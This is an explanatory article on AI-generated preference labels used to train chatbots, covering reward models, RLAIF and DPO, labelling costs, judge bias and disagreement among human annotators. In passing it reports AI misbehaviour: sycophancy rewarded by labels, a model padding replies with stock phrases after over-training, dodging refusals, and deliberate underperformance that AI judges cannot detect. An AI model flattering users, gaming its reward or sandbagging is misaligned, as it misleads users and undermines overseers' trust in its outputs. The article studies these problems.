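# AI-Generated Feedback Labels: Scale, Subjectivity, Bias and the Use of Real User Behaviour

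## Preference labels and the people or models that supply them

An AI-generated feedback label is a language model's judgement of how good an answer is, usually one written by another language model. Developers use these labels in the later stages of training chatbots and similar systems. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make its answers reliably helpful, honest or safe. Developers then train it towards these qualities, partly on records of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. At first, people supplied these records. Language models now supply many of them, faster and more cheaply, and some researchers try to derive them from the behaviour of ordinary users.

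Comparisons are useful because judging is easier than writing. Many people who could not write a good poem can say which of two poems they prefer. Comparisons also suit questions with no single right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. When a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum, developers often do not need anyone's opinion.

### From one label to a trained model

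*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which a customer tells a shop that an order is several days late and asks for an update. Answer A apologises for the delay and promises that the staff are doing their best to sort it out. Answer B replies that stuff happens and that the package will get there when it gets there. Almost anyone would pick A. A preference label is the record of that choice, made up of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. An annotator is a person whom a developer pays or recruits to make such choices, and is usually not the person who asked the question. In Xiao and Zhu's example, a language model makes the choice, so the model is an AI judge and its choice is an AI label.

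The label records very little information. Neither answer tells the customer where the parcel is. A wins because B is worse, and the label doesn't record the fault they share. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown but may still be wrong. The strength of a preference is often lost too. Some labelling screens offer a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the result to A or B before training.

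From many thousands of labels, developers train a reward model. This is a second language model, with its output layer changed so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the labels. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, the probability that A is preferred is the logistic function of their difference:

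$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model, partway through training, gives the apologetic answer 2.0 and the rude one 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that the apologetic answer is preferred. Equal rewards would give 0.5. Rewards are meaningful only relative to each other, so adding ten points to both would leave the probability at 0.82.

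Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The error on each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If the annotator picked A, the error is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator picked B, the error is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, and training pushes the gap between the two rewards in the opposite direction, about four and a half times as strongly. A label that contradicts the reward model's current ordering therefore changes the model more than one that agrees, whether or not the label is correct.

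The language model that developers want to improve is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Here, each action is the choice of the next word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its earlier version, because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement and optimising too far for its score makes the policy worse. After enough rounds, the policy writes fewer replies like B, even to customers whose complaints no annotator has read.

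Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this machinery and takes the labels from an AI judge; Lambert traces it to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the machinery instead. It drops the separate reward model and puts in its place a quantity computed from the policy itself:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}$$

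Here π(A) is the probability that the policy writes A, π_ref(A) is that probability before this stage of training, and β is a constant that sets how close the policy must stay to its starting point. The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, with this quantity as each answer's reward, and training on a pair makes A more likely relative to B in one step. DPO works with labels from either people or AI judges.

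Neither formula depends on who supplied the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reward stands for whatever aspects of an answer the annotator or feedback system used to judge it. The reward model therefore learns to favour courtesy if annotators reward it, or length if an AI judge does, and this does not show up in the error it minimises.

### Too many outputs, and outputs too hard to check

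The demand for AI labels is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose outputs are too many, or too hard, for people to check unaided. Published definitions tend to stress either the volume or the difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also starts from tasks too complex for people to verify directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two cases in which human supervision falls short: when an AI agent works faster than a person can review, and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise.

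Any literate adult can choose between the two replies to the customer, but at a minute per comparison, a million comparisons take about 16,700 hours, or some eight years of full-time work for one person. Hiring more annotators solves this problem, though it costs money. It does not make up for a lack of expertise. If the two answers are long mathematical proofs and one contains a subtle gap, annotators without the training to find it will produce unreliable labels, however many of them there are.

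AI labels address the problem of volume because a language model can compare answers around the clock and many copies can run at once. On outputs that are too hard to check, the labels help only if the AI judge is right, and people are least able to tell whether it is. A developer can compare the judge with human experts on cases the experts understand, but agreement on those cases doesn't show how well the judge does on the rest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this a potential "dependency trap", because people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

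One proposed solution is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds the evidence for debate mainly theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Plain AI labels are used much more widely. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use no human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models, though nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels those companies used for their latest models.

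### Three complaints

Human labels are costly and subjective, and AI labels carry the biases of the model that made them. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) brought these earlier criticisms together and proposed learning from users' own conversations instead.

Human labels involve expenses and delays well beyond annotators' wages. In a typical purchase described by Lambert, the buyer and a data company agree on detailed instructions, including corner cases and priorities, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Such a contract costs around $500,000 and is considered small. For mathematics and programming, where annotators need real expertise, buyers must book weeks ahead. Training also seems to work best on comparisons between answers from the current model or a closely related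 one, so buyers may have to pay for new labels with each generation of models. Lambert cautions that there is little public documentation of this need.

Subjectivity here means variation in labels that comes from real differences in taste, values or reading of the task, rather than from carelessness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data as ground truth like that in a mathematical dataset, because people make these judgements under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. Collecting more labels does not remove these differences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's comparisons produces a single score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the training procedure weighs their answers, not a neutral "human preference".

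Shi and colleagues combine this complaint with a separate objection, that annotators may agree with one another and still differ from the people who will use the model. Recruiting more annotators from the same pool would make the labels more precise but leave that gap in place.

Xiao and Zhu present AI feedback as an answer to both cost and subjectivity, because it scales well and is generally more consistent than human feedback. The argument is strong on cost but weaker than it looks on subjectivity, because a consistent AI judge removes disagreement from the data without resolving it among people. Xiao and Zhu themselves recommend AI feedback mainly for well-defined tasks with objective measures of performance, and human feedback for tasks that depend on values or subtle context.

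Lambert calls human preference data "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data "low-noise and high-bias". Noise is random error, which tends to cancel out over many labels, while bias is error in a consistent direction, which collecting more labels does not remove. Judge bias occurs when something that should not count, such as an answer's length or the order in which the two answers appear, systematically affects an AI judge's verdict. When developers train a model on verdicts from the same model or a similar one, Shi and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which outputs increasingly reflect the model's own leanings. Human data is low-bias only in relative terms. Lambert's own list of biases found in preference data includes a preference for long answers, for certain kinds of formatting and for flattery, and he attributes the preference for flattery to people.

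### Whose judgement a label records

Annotators, AI judges and users can all give a verdict on the same pair of answers, but they will give different kinds of verdict.

An annotator takes no part in the conversation being labelled, and so has to imagine what the user would want while applying the developer's instructions, which can run to many pages. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the resulting label reflects the developer's policy and how much reflects the annotator's own taste. In *Lecture 8*, part of a 2026 course on the subject, Lambert lists among the open questions whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether labels made in a workplace carry over to end users. The annotator's distance from the conversation may help, because people who judge answers to their own questions may reward sycophancy, which means telling them what they want to hear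 at the expense of truth or their own interests. For that reason Lambert, crediting the AI researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers.

An AI judge's label depends on choices made by several people, none of whom looked at the two answers being compared. Someone writes the judge's instructions, which in Xiao and Zhu's example state that a good response should be courteous, clear and concise, address the concern directly, and offer helpful information or a solution. How the model applies these criteria depends on its training, which may have included labels from earlier annotators.

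Of the sources of preference labels, only users judge answers to their own problems. Companies already collect some of these judgements by asking users to pick between two answers shown side by side, providing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or letting users select from a set of generated images. Whether companies use these choices for training or only to compare models varies by product. Users also reveal what they think of an answer without being asked. The customer who receives answer A may well reply, "But where is my parcel?", pointing out the fault that both the annotator and the AI judge missed. This message is a user signal, which is anything a real user does in ordinary use that bears on the quality of an answer.

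User signals come only from people who choose to react, and they cover only problems those people can notice. A customer knows that a parcel hasn't arrived, but may not know that a confident answer about the right to a refund is wrong. Most signals also concern a single answer, while a preference label compares two, so someone or something has to work out what the user objected to and find or write a better answer. Shi and colleagues use a language model for this, so a label that starts with a user's reaction can still depend on an AI's interpretation of what the user meant.

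## How AI labels are produced and what they cost

To label answers with a language model, a developer needs a set of prompts, at least two answers to each, and written instructions for the model. The basic process has changed little since 2022, though the details differ between projects.

### The labelling procedure

The first step in producing AI labels is to generate the answers that will be labelled. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, generated both answers in each pair with the model they were about to train, so that the labels would cover the kind of text it writes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, generated four answers per prompt with models chosen at random from a pool of 17. Models from one family tend to share a style, and if that family also gives the best answers, a model trained on the labels will learn that the style itself is good.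 Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same families to keep style from predicting quality.

The developer then writes the judge's instructions. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a model compare summaries of Reddit posts. Their prompt contained a preamble, sometimes a few worked examples, the post with its two summaries, and a last line, "Preferred Summary=", for the judge to complete. In the short preamble they only asked which summary was better, while in the long one they defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, as a manual for human annotators might. The long preamble raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.4%. Adding eight worked examples to it cut agreement to 69.8%, perhaps because the judge already understood the task and the examples distracted it. Later projects still use examples, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes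 giving judges the human annotators' own guideline and up to eight labelled comparisons.

Many developers now split the instructions into a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge can check one by one. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include clear organisation. Writing a rubric by hand for every prompt would bring back the cost that AI labels were meant to remove, so a language model usually writes it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that such rubrics led to more accurate judgements when the model writing them could see a reference answer.

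The judge can compare two answers or score each one. It often writes out its reasons first, and the developer adds them to the prompt before asking for the verdict. The verdict is a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), which gives more information than the name of the winner.

Suppose the customer with the late parcel receives two new replies. Reply C asks for the order number so that the staff can trace the parcel, and reply D apologises at length. When C is shown first, the judge gives the token "1" a probability of 0.60 and the token "2" a probability of 0.15, and spreads the rest over irrelevant tokens. Dividing each of the two probabilities by their sum gives a soft label of 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D, whereas a hard label would record only that C won.

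Judges tend to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so the developer asks again with D first. This time C gets 0.6, and the label becomes the average of the two readings, 0.7 for C and 0.3 for D. If coming first adds a fixed amount to an answer's probability, that amount is 0.1 here, and averaging cancels it. Real order effects are less regular, so some bias may remain.

The reward model can learn from the soft label directly. If p is the probability it gives to C being the better reply, its error on this pair is

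$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1 - p)$$

This error is smallest when p is 0.7, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means a gap of about 0.85 between the two rewards. With a hard label, the error would be −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training would keep widening the gap between the rewards for two replies that the judge had found fairly close.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, but were difficult to obtain when the labels came with written reasons. The reasons usually named the winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that even a confident verdict counted as a mild preference. Without this limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

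When the judge gives scores, the developer has to combine them. Cui and colleagues had the judge score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and averaged the four scores to train a reward model. Ranking four answers gives up to six pairs, and ranking nine gives up to 36. For DPO, developers usually record only which answer in each pair scored higher. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses nearly the same scoring scheme but chooses which two answers to compare so that each label is more informative.

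AI feedback can also be used without stored labels. Lee and colleagues tested a version in which the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained on stored labels from a judge of the same size. But this method must run the judge on every answer the policy writes during training, whereas a stored label requires running it only once.

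### What the AI replaced in three early projects

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, replaced human labels with AI labels for harmlessness only. Their model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers. An AI judge then compared pairs of answers using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge produced 182,831 comparisons. People wrote the principles, the worked examples and 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and also supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

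Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. They had instructions to prefer answers that explained a refusal over answers that dodged the question, but the people who had earlier labelled the training data had simply picked the more harmless answer, and so had often rewarded dodging. Some of the AI labels' advantage may therefore come from better instructions. When trained for too long on the AI labels, the model began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies.

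Lee and colleagues at Google made the missing direct comparison by training otherwise similar policies on human or AI labels for the same pairs. People still wrote the AI judge's instructions, and the pairs came from existing human preference datasets. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a baseline trained without preference labels 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. They preferred the policy trained on human labels to the same baseline 73% and 64% of the time, and the differences between the two policies were not statistically significant. On the harmless dialogue task, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, against 76% from the one trained on human labels.

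The best judge prompt agreed with human labels on 78% of summary comparisons, compared with an earlier estimate of 73–77% for agreement between people on the same dataset. This somewhat overstates the judge's performance, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on comparisons where the annotator expressed high confidence. Agreement also depended heavily on the judge's size, falling to 62.7% with the smallest model they tried.

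*UltraFeedback* extended AI labels from particular tasks to a general dataset that anyone could use. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored and critiqued 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts, yielding about 340,000 pairs. People chose the sources of the prompts and defined what each score meant. As a check, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student in 59.7% of comparisons and with the majority in 68.6%, while the students agreed with one another in about 57%. Random choice would have given 33% agreement.

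A reward model trained only on these AI labels predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding human labels from three of those datasets raised the average to 71.0%. On the fourth, which supplied no training data, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels seem to have helped the model mainly to predict the preferences of the groups that made them.

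### Written principles in current training

Laboratories still use the method, though with much longer documents. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude uses it to create several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". The new constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of Anthropic's reasons, because Anthropic believes that a model that understands why it should behave in a certain way will cope better with unforeseen situations. The announcement does not give the number of labels Claude produces.

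A long essay is harder to apply to a pair of answers than a one-line principle. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 divide the constitution among several copies of itself, each of which turned its part into rubric items. Every item had a quotation from the constitution, a definition of the behaviour, a scale with each level described, and notes for the grader. The researchers left out some behaviours, such as deliberate underperformance, because a judge cannot detect them in a single answer. Spotting underperformance requires knowing how well the model could have done.

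Other companies combine sources. Lambert reports that NVIDIA has trained its Nemotron models on both purchased human preferences and feedback from language models, and that OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer to its written safety policies. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback but expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. He also notes that companies across the industry regard their human data as a major competitive advantage.

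### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of each label from 2023 price lists. An AI comparison of two summaries used 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, and running it with the summaries in both orders would cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's rates. For a human label, they applied a commercial rate of $0.11 per 50 words to 304 words of reading, which gave $0.67. These estimates exclude the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge. The AI estimate also uses GPT-4's price, although the labels in the experiments came from Google's PaLM 2.

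In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent used nine answers to each prompt, which make 36 possible pairs. Labelling one prompt with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo cost 0.32 yuan, or less than 0.01 yuan a pair if it compared all 36. Having three annotators label a single pair cost 6.3 yuan. The researchers put the human cost of a whole prompt at about 150 yuan, though 36 pairs at 6.3 yuan each would cost about 227. Either figure is several hundred times the cost of using GPT-3.5 Turbo.

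Two papers give newer estimates for simpler kinds of labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) covers hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers opinions about particular features of a product or service.

| Source | Label | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Comparison of two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
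| Li and colleagues | Comparison of two answers | ¥6.3 (three annotators) | under ¥0.01 |
| Lambert | Preference label, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Hate speech in a comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Opinions in a text | £0.41 (three annotators) | $0.0025 to $0.36 |

The range in the last row is wide because the cost depends on the model. The low figure is for a model that the researchers would run themselves, and the high one is for GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model at the time, processing about 10,000 tokens per text. A developer who uses the strongest model with long reasoning may therefore save little on easy labels, which people can also produce cheaply. Commercial prices may also rise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) points out that AI companies have been selling their services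 at a considerable loss.

The price of human labels doesn't reflect discarded answers or the time annotators need. In the same work, crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard so many workers' answers that 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. At that speed, a million comparisons would take one person more than 55 years of full-time work.

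### Questions with a right answer

Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of AI labels depended on the type of question. They had people check samples of 500 pairs. The basic AI labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% in mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than random guessing.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. The judge could not solve all the problems itself. Even when it could, it did not reliably follow all the steps in its instructions, which were to work out the solution, check both answers against it and then score them. Instead, it tended to give higher scores to more detailed and better presented answers. Detail and presentation are some guide to the quality of an answer to an open question, but an incorrect calculation can also be well presented. Cui and colleagues saw a related weakness in GPT-4. Its verdicts on reasoning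 tasks differed from the students' majority view, while those of an expert who worked out the correct answers were close to it.

To address this, Li and colleagues split the judging into two steps. The judge first checked each final answer against a standard solution and ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. It then compared the reasoning of the correct answers and treated the wrong ones as tied. Overall accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.35%, reaching 80% in mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on open questions stayed at 78% because they had no standard solution to check against. The price per prompt rose only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan, but that excludes the standard solutions, which came with public datasets or which someone would have to write.

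The errors affected training. After training on the basic labels, the policy won more human-judged comparisons, mainly because its style had improved, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. With the multi-stage labels, that share rose by 2.08%. Current models solve far more problems than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, so the gap between mathematics and open questions is probably smaller now.

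### Many labels from one judge

Buying more labels from the same AI judge reduces noise but not bias, because all of them share that judge's biases.

Asking the same judge about the same pair repeatedly does not solve this problem. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 sets of reasons for each verdict and averaged the results, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. Sixteen samples did no better than four. Bai and colleagues, however, saw a small gain from averaging five samples. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that judges that write their own rubrics do worse than judges given rubrics written by people, and that extra computation at the time of judging does not close the gap.

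Varying the judges' instructions is more promising. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten judges a different rubric. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in preference scores, the average of all ten explained about 50%, and a trained combination explained 58%. However, the preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. The result shows that several judges can predict a model's imitation of people better than one can. It does not show whether the judges would share the same mistakes about real people.

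## Disagreement among people and what one label hides

Two annotators may choose different answers because one made a mistake, because they read an unclear request differently, or because they want different things from an answer. The labels look the same in all three cases. Developers commonly merge several people's labels into one before training, which hides the disagreement.

### Why annotators disagree

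*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of human labels, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

The researchers then read samples of these cases to find the causes, and could assign several to one case. Answer length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22% of cases, respectively. When a user told the models to pretend to be a database server, one described itself in prose and the other showed a command prompt and waited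 for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the request. Errors in the answers, which some annotators missed or took less seriously than others, contributed to 14% and 24%.

People can also notice the same things about two answers and still prefer different ones. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 21 pairs of answers chosen because people disagreed about them. They agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time but on single attributes 92.8% of the time, so they seem mainly to have weighed the same strengths and weaknesses differently. When AI judges picked different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time on whether the final answers were correct, so different weighting does not explain all of their disagreement.

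### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages of agreement are hard to interpret, because two people who chose at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators each compare a short and a long answer to 100 prompts:

| | Second annotator: short | Second annotator: long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: short | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator: long | 15 | 25 | 40 |
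| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 prompts. Each picked the short answer 60% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated, they would both pick short on about 36 prompts and both pick long on about 16, and agree on 52. Kappa is the agreement they reached beyond chance, divided by the most they could have reached:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Because one annotator accepted everything, the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, which made their kappa 0. Their high agreement is therefore no evidence that they would recognise the same bad item.

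When annotators use a scale, researchers often weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so that "much better" against "much worse" counts far more than a difference of one step. Weighted kappas for four sets of preference labels vary widely:

| Dataset | What people judged | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, all labels | Which answer is better | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | Each answer's helpfulness, compared afterwards | 0.389 |
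| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | Which answer is better | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Which answer is better | 0.890 |

Filtering partly explains the high figures. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected up to five labels for each pair, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three labels closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2. The procedure deletes both 2s and rounds the average of the rest to −2, so a panel that split three to two is recorded as three people in near agreement. Wang and colleagues say that the filtering contributed to their kappa, along with stricter recruitment and quality control. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness scores rose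 from 0.465 to 0.706 after measures that included the same selection of three annotators.

### How much disagreement better instructions can remove

One defence of such filtering is that much disagreement is only noise. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) accept this for tasks with an observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and small pilot studies to reduce this noise. But when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience, for example to decide whether a remark is sexist, Kraus and Kroll want researchers to keep the disagreement and analyse it.

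People can disagree considerably with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Leaving ties aside, suppose each person has a fixed preference and departs from it at random 20% of the time. Each would repeat an earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two people with the same preference would agree with each other equally often. This much disagreement between people can therefore arise without any difference in taste. The sample is small, though, and some participants may have changed their minds.

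Instructions can also raise agreement without making the labels better. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers in Los Angeles who sorted television programmes by violence under strict definitions. Their coders agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. In the necklace example, an instruction to prefer concise answers would make the annotators agree, but only by replacing their tastes with the developer's.

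### What a majority label and a single reward lose

Suppose 60% of people want a short answer to a question and 40% want a long one. If a developer asks a large panel and records only the majority's choice, every label favours the short answer, just as if everyone wanted one. Training on these labels pushes the predicted probability that a person prefers the short answer towards 1.

Keeping every individual label avoids this first loss, because together the labels act like a soft label of 0.6 for the short answer. But the policy can still lose the minority. For a policy that starts out equally likely to write either answer, the DPO formula gives

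$$\frac{\pi(\text{short})}{\pi(\text{long})} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is about 58, so the policy writes the short answer 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would write short answers 60% of the time, matching the split. But it would choose lengths without regard to who was asking, so only 52% of users would get the kind they wanted (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if every answer were short. To do better than 60%, the policy needs information about the user.

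A single reward can also put first an answer that is nobody's first choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on mixed groups ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers. Suppose there are now four answers: short, medium, long, and a clumsily written one of medium length. The 60% rank them short, medium, clumsy, long. The 40% rank them long, medium, clumsy, short. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the results are:

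| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against clumsy | Against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 60% | 33% |
| Long | 40% | 40% | 40% | – | 40% |

The medium answer gets the highest reward, although everyone prefers some other answer to it and most people prefer the short one. It wins because everyone prefers it to the clumsy answer. If the developer leaves out the clumsy answer, the averages become 60% for short, 50% for medium and 40% for long, and the short answer comes first. So the ranking of the good answers depends on which bad ones the developer includes.

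A compromise on length may suit most people fairly well, but there may be no useful compromise between helping with a request and refusing it. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, warns that a single reward fitted to judgements from many cultures could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds.

### Errors that annotators share

Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, which kappa does not detect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for such mistakes in ratings of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, it contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error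 lowered the overall rating.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Making factual errors or misstating information from the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts. Crowdworkers also found it hard to judge facts separately from general quality. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in an answer that had been written for a different prompt, although its facts were no worse.

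In a second experiment with 1,500 texts, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 texts for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all the texts, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone does not show whether tone raised the ratings. The altered instructions give more direct evidence that tone affected judgements of fact.

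The researchers also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

Later projects have tried to make annotators check answers more carefully. Wang and colleagues hired people with relevant degrees or work experience for scientific and programming questions, and encouraged annotators to verify claims online. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators told to focus on substance mentioned style in only 5.9% of their written reasons. This is weak evidence that style had no influence, because people may not notice that a confident tone has swayed them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that an average bias can hide differences between people. For example, annotators may favour long answers on average but often disagree about how long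 an answer should be.

### Annotators and users

Annotators follow instructions that users have never seen. Wang and colleagues asked annotators judging code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, but a user who wants a quick one-line fix may care about neither. The company that manages the annotators may matter too. In the same project, annotators from one company more often gave strong verdicts and those from another more often gave mild ones, though the second group also worked on different prompts. Annotators also have nothing at stake if they overlook an error, whereas a customer who is told the wrong deadline for a refund may lose the money.

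Even an annotator who shares the user's wishes can choose only between the answers on offer. If both are secular, the label cannot record that the annotator wanted a religious one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Someone struggling with a loss, for example, might want an answer that affirms their faith, or a secular one. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also put the same prompts to 21 language models in English. The models' answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, covering only 41% of the human preferences.

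*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers, covering how researchers collect feedback and from whom. The paper concluded that it was unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on highly subjective preferences and values.

### What AI judges do with disagreement

AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% among people and over 90% among AI judges. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people gave the same verdict on research ideas 44% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 82% of the time. People directly contradicted each other in only 10% of cases, so in most of their disagreements one person called a tie.

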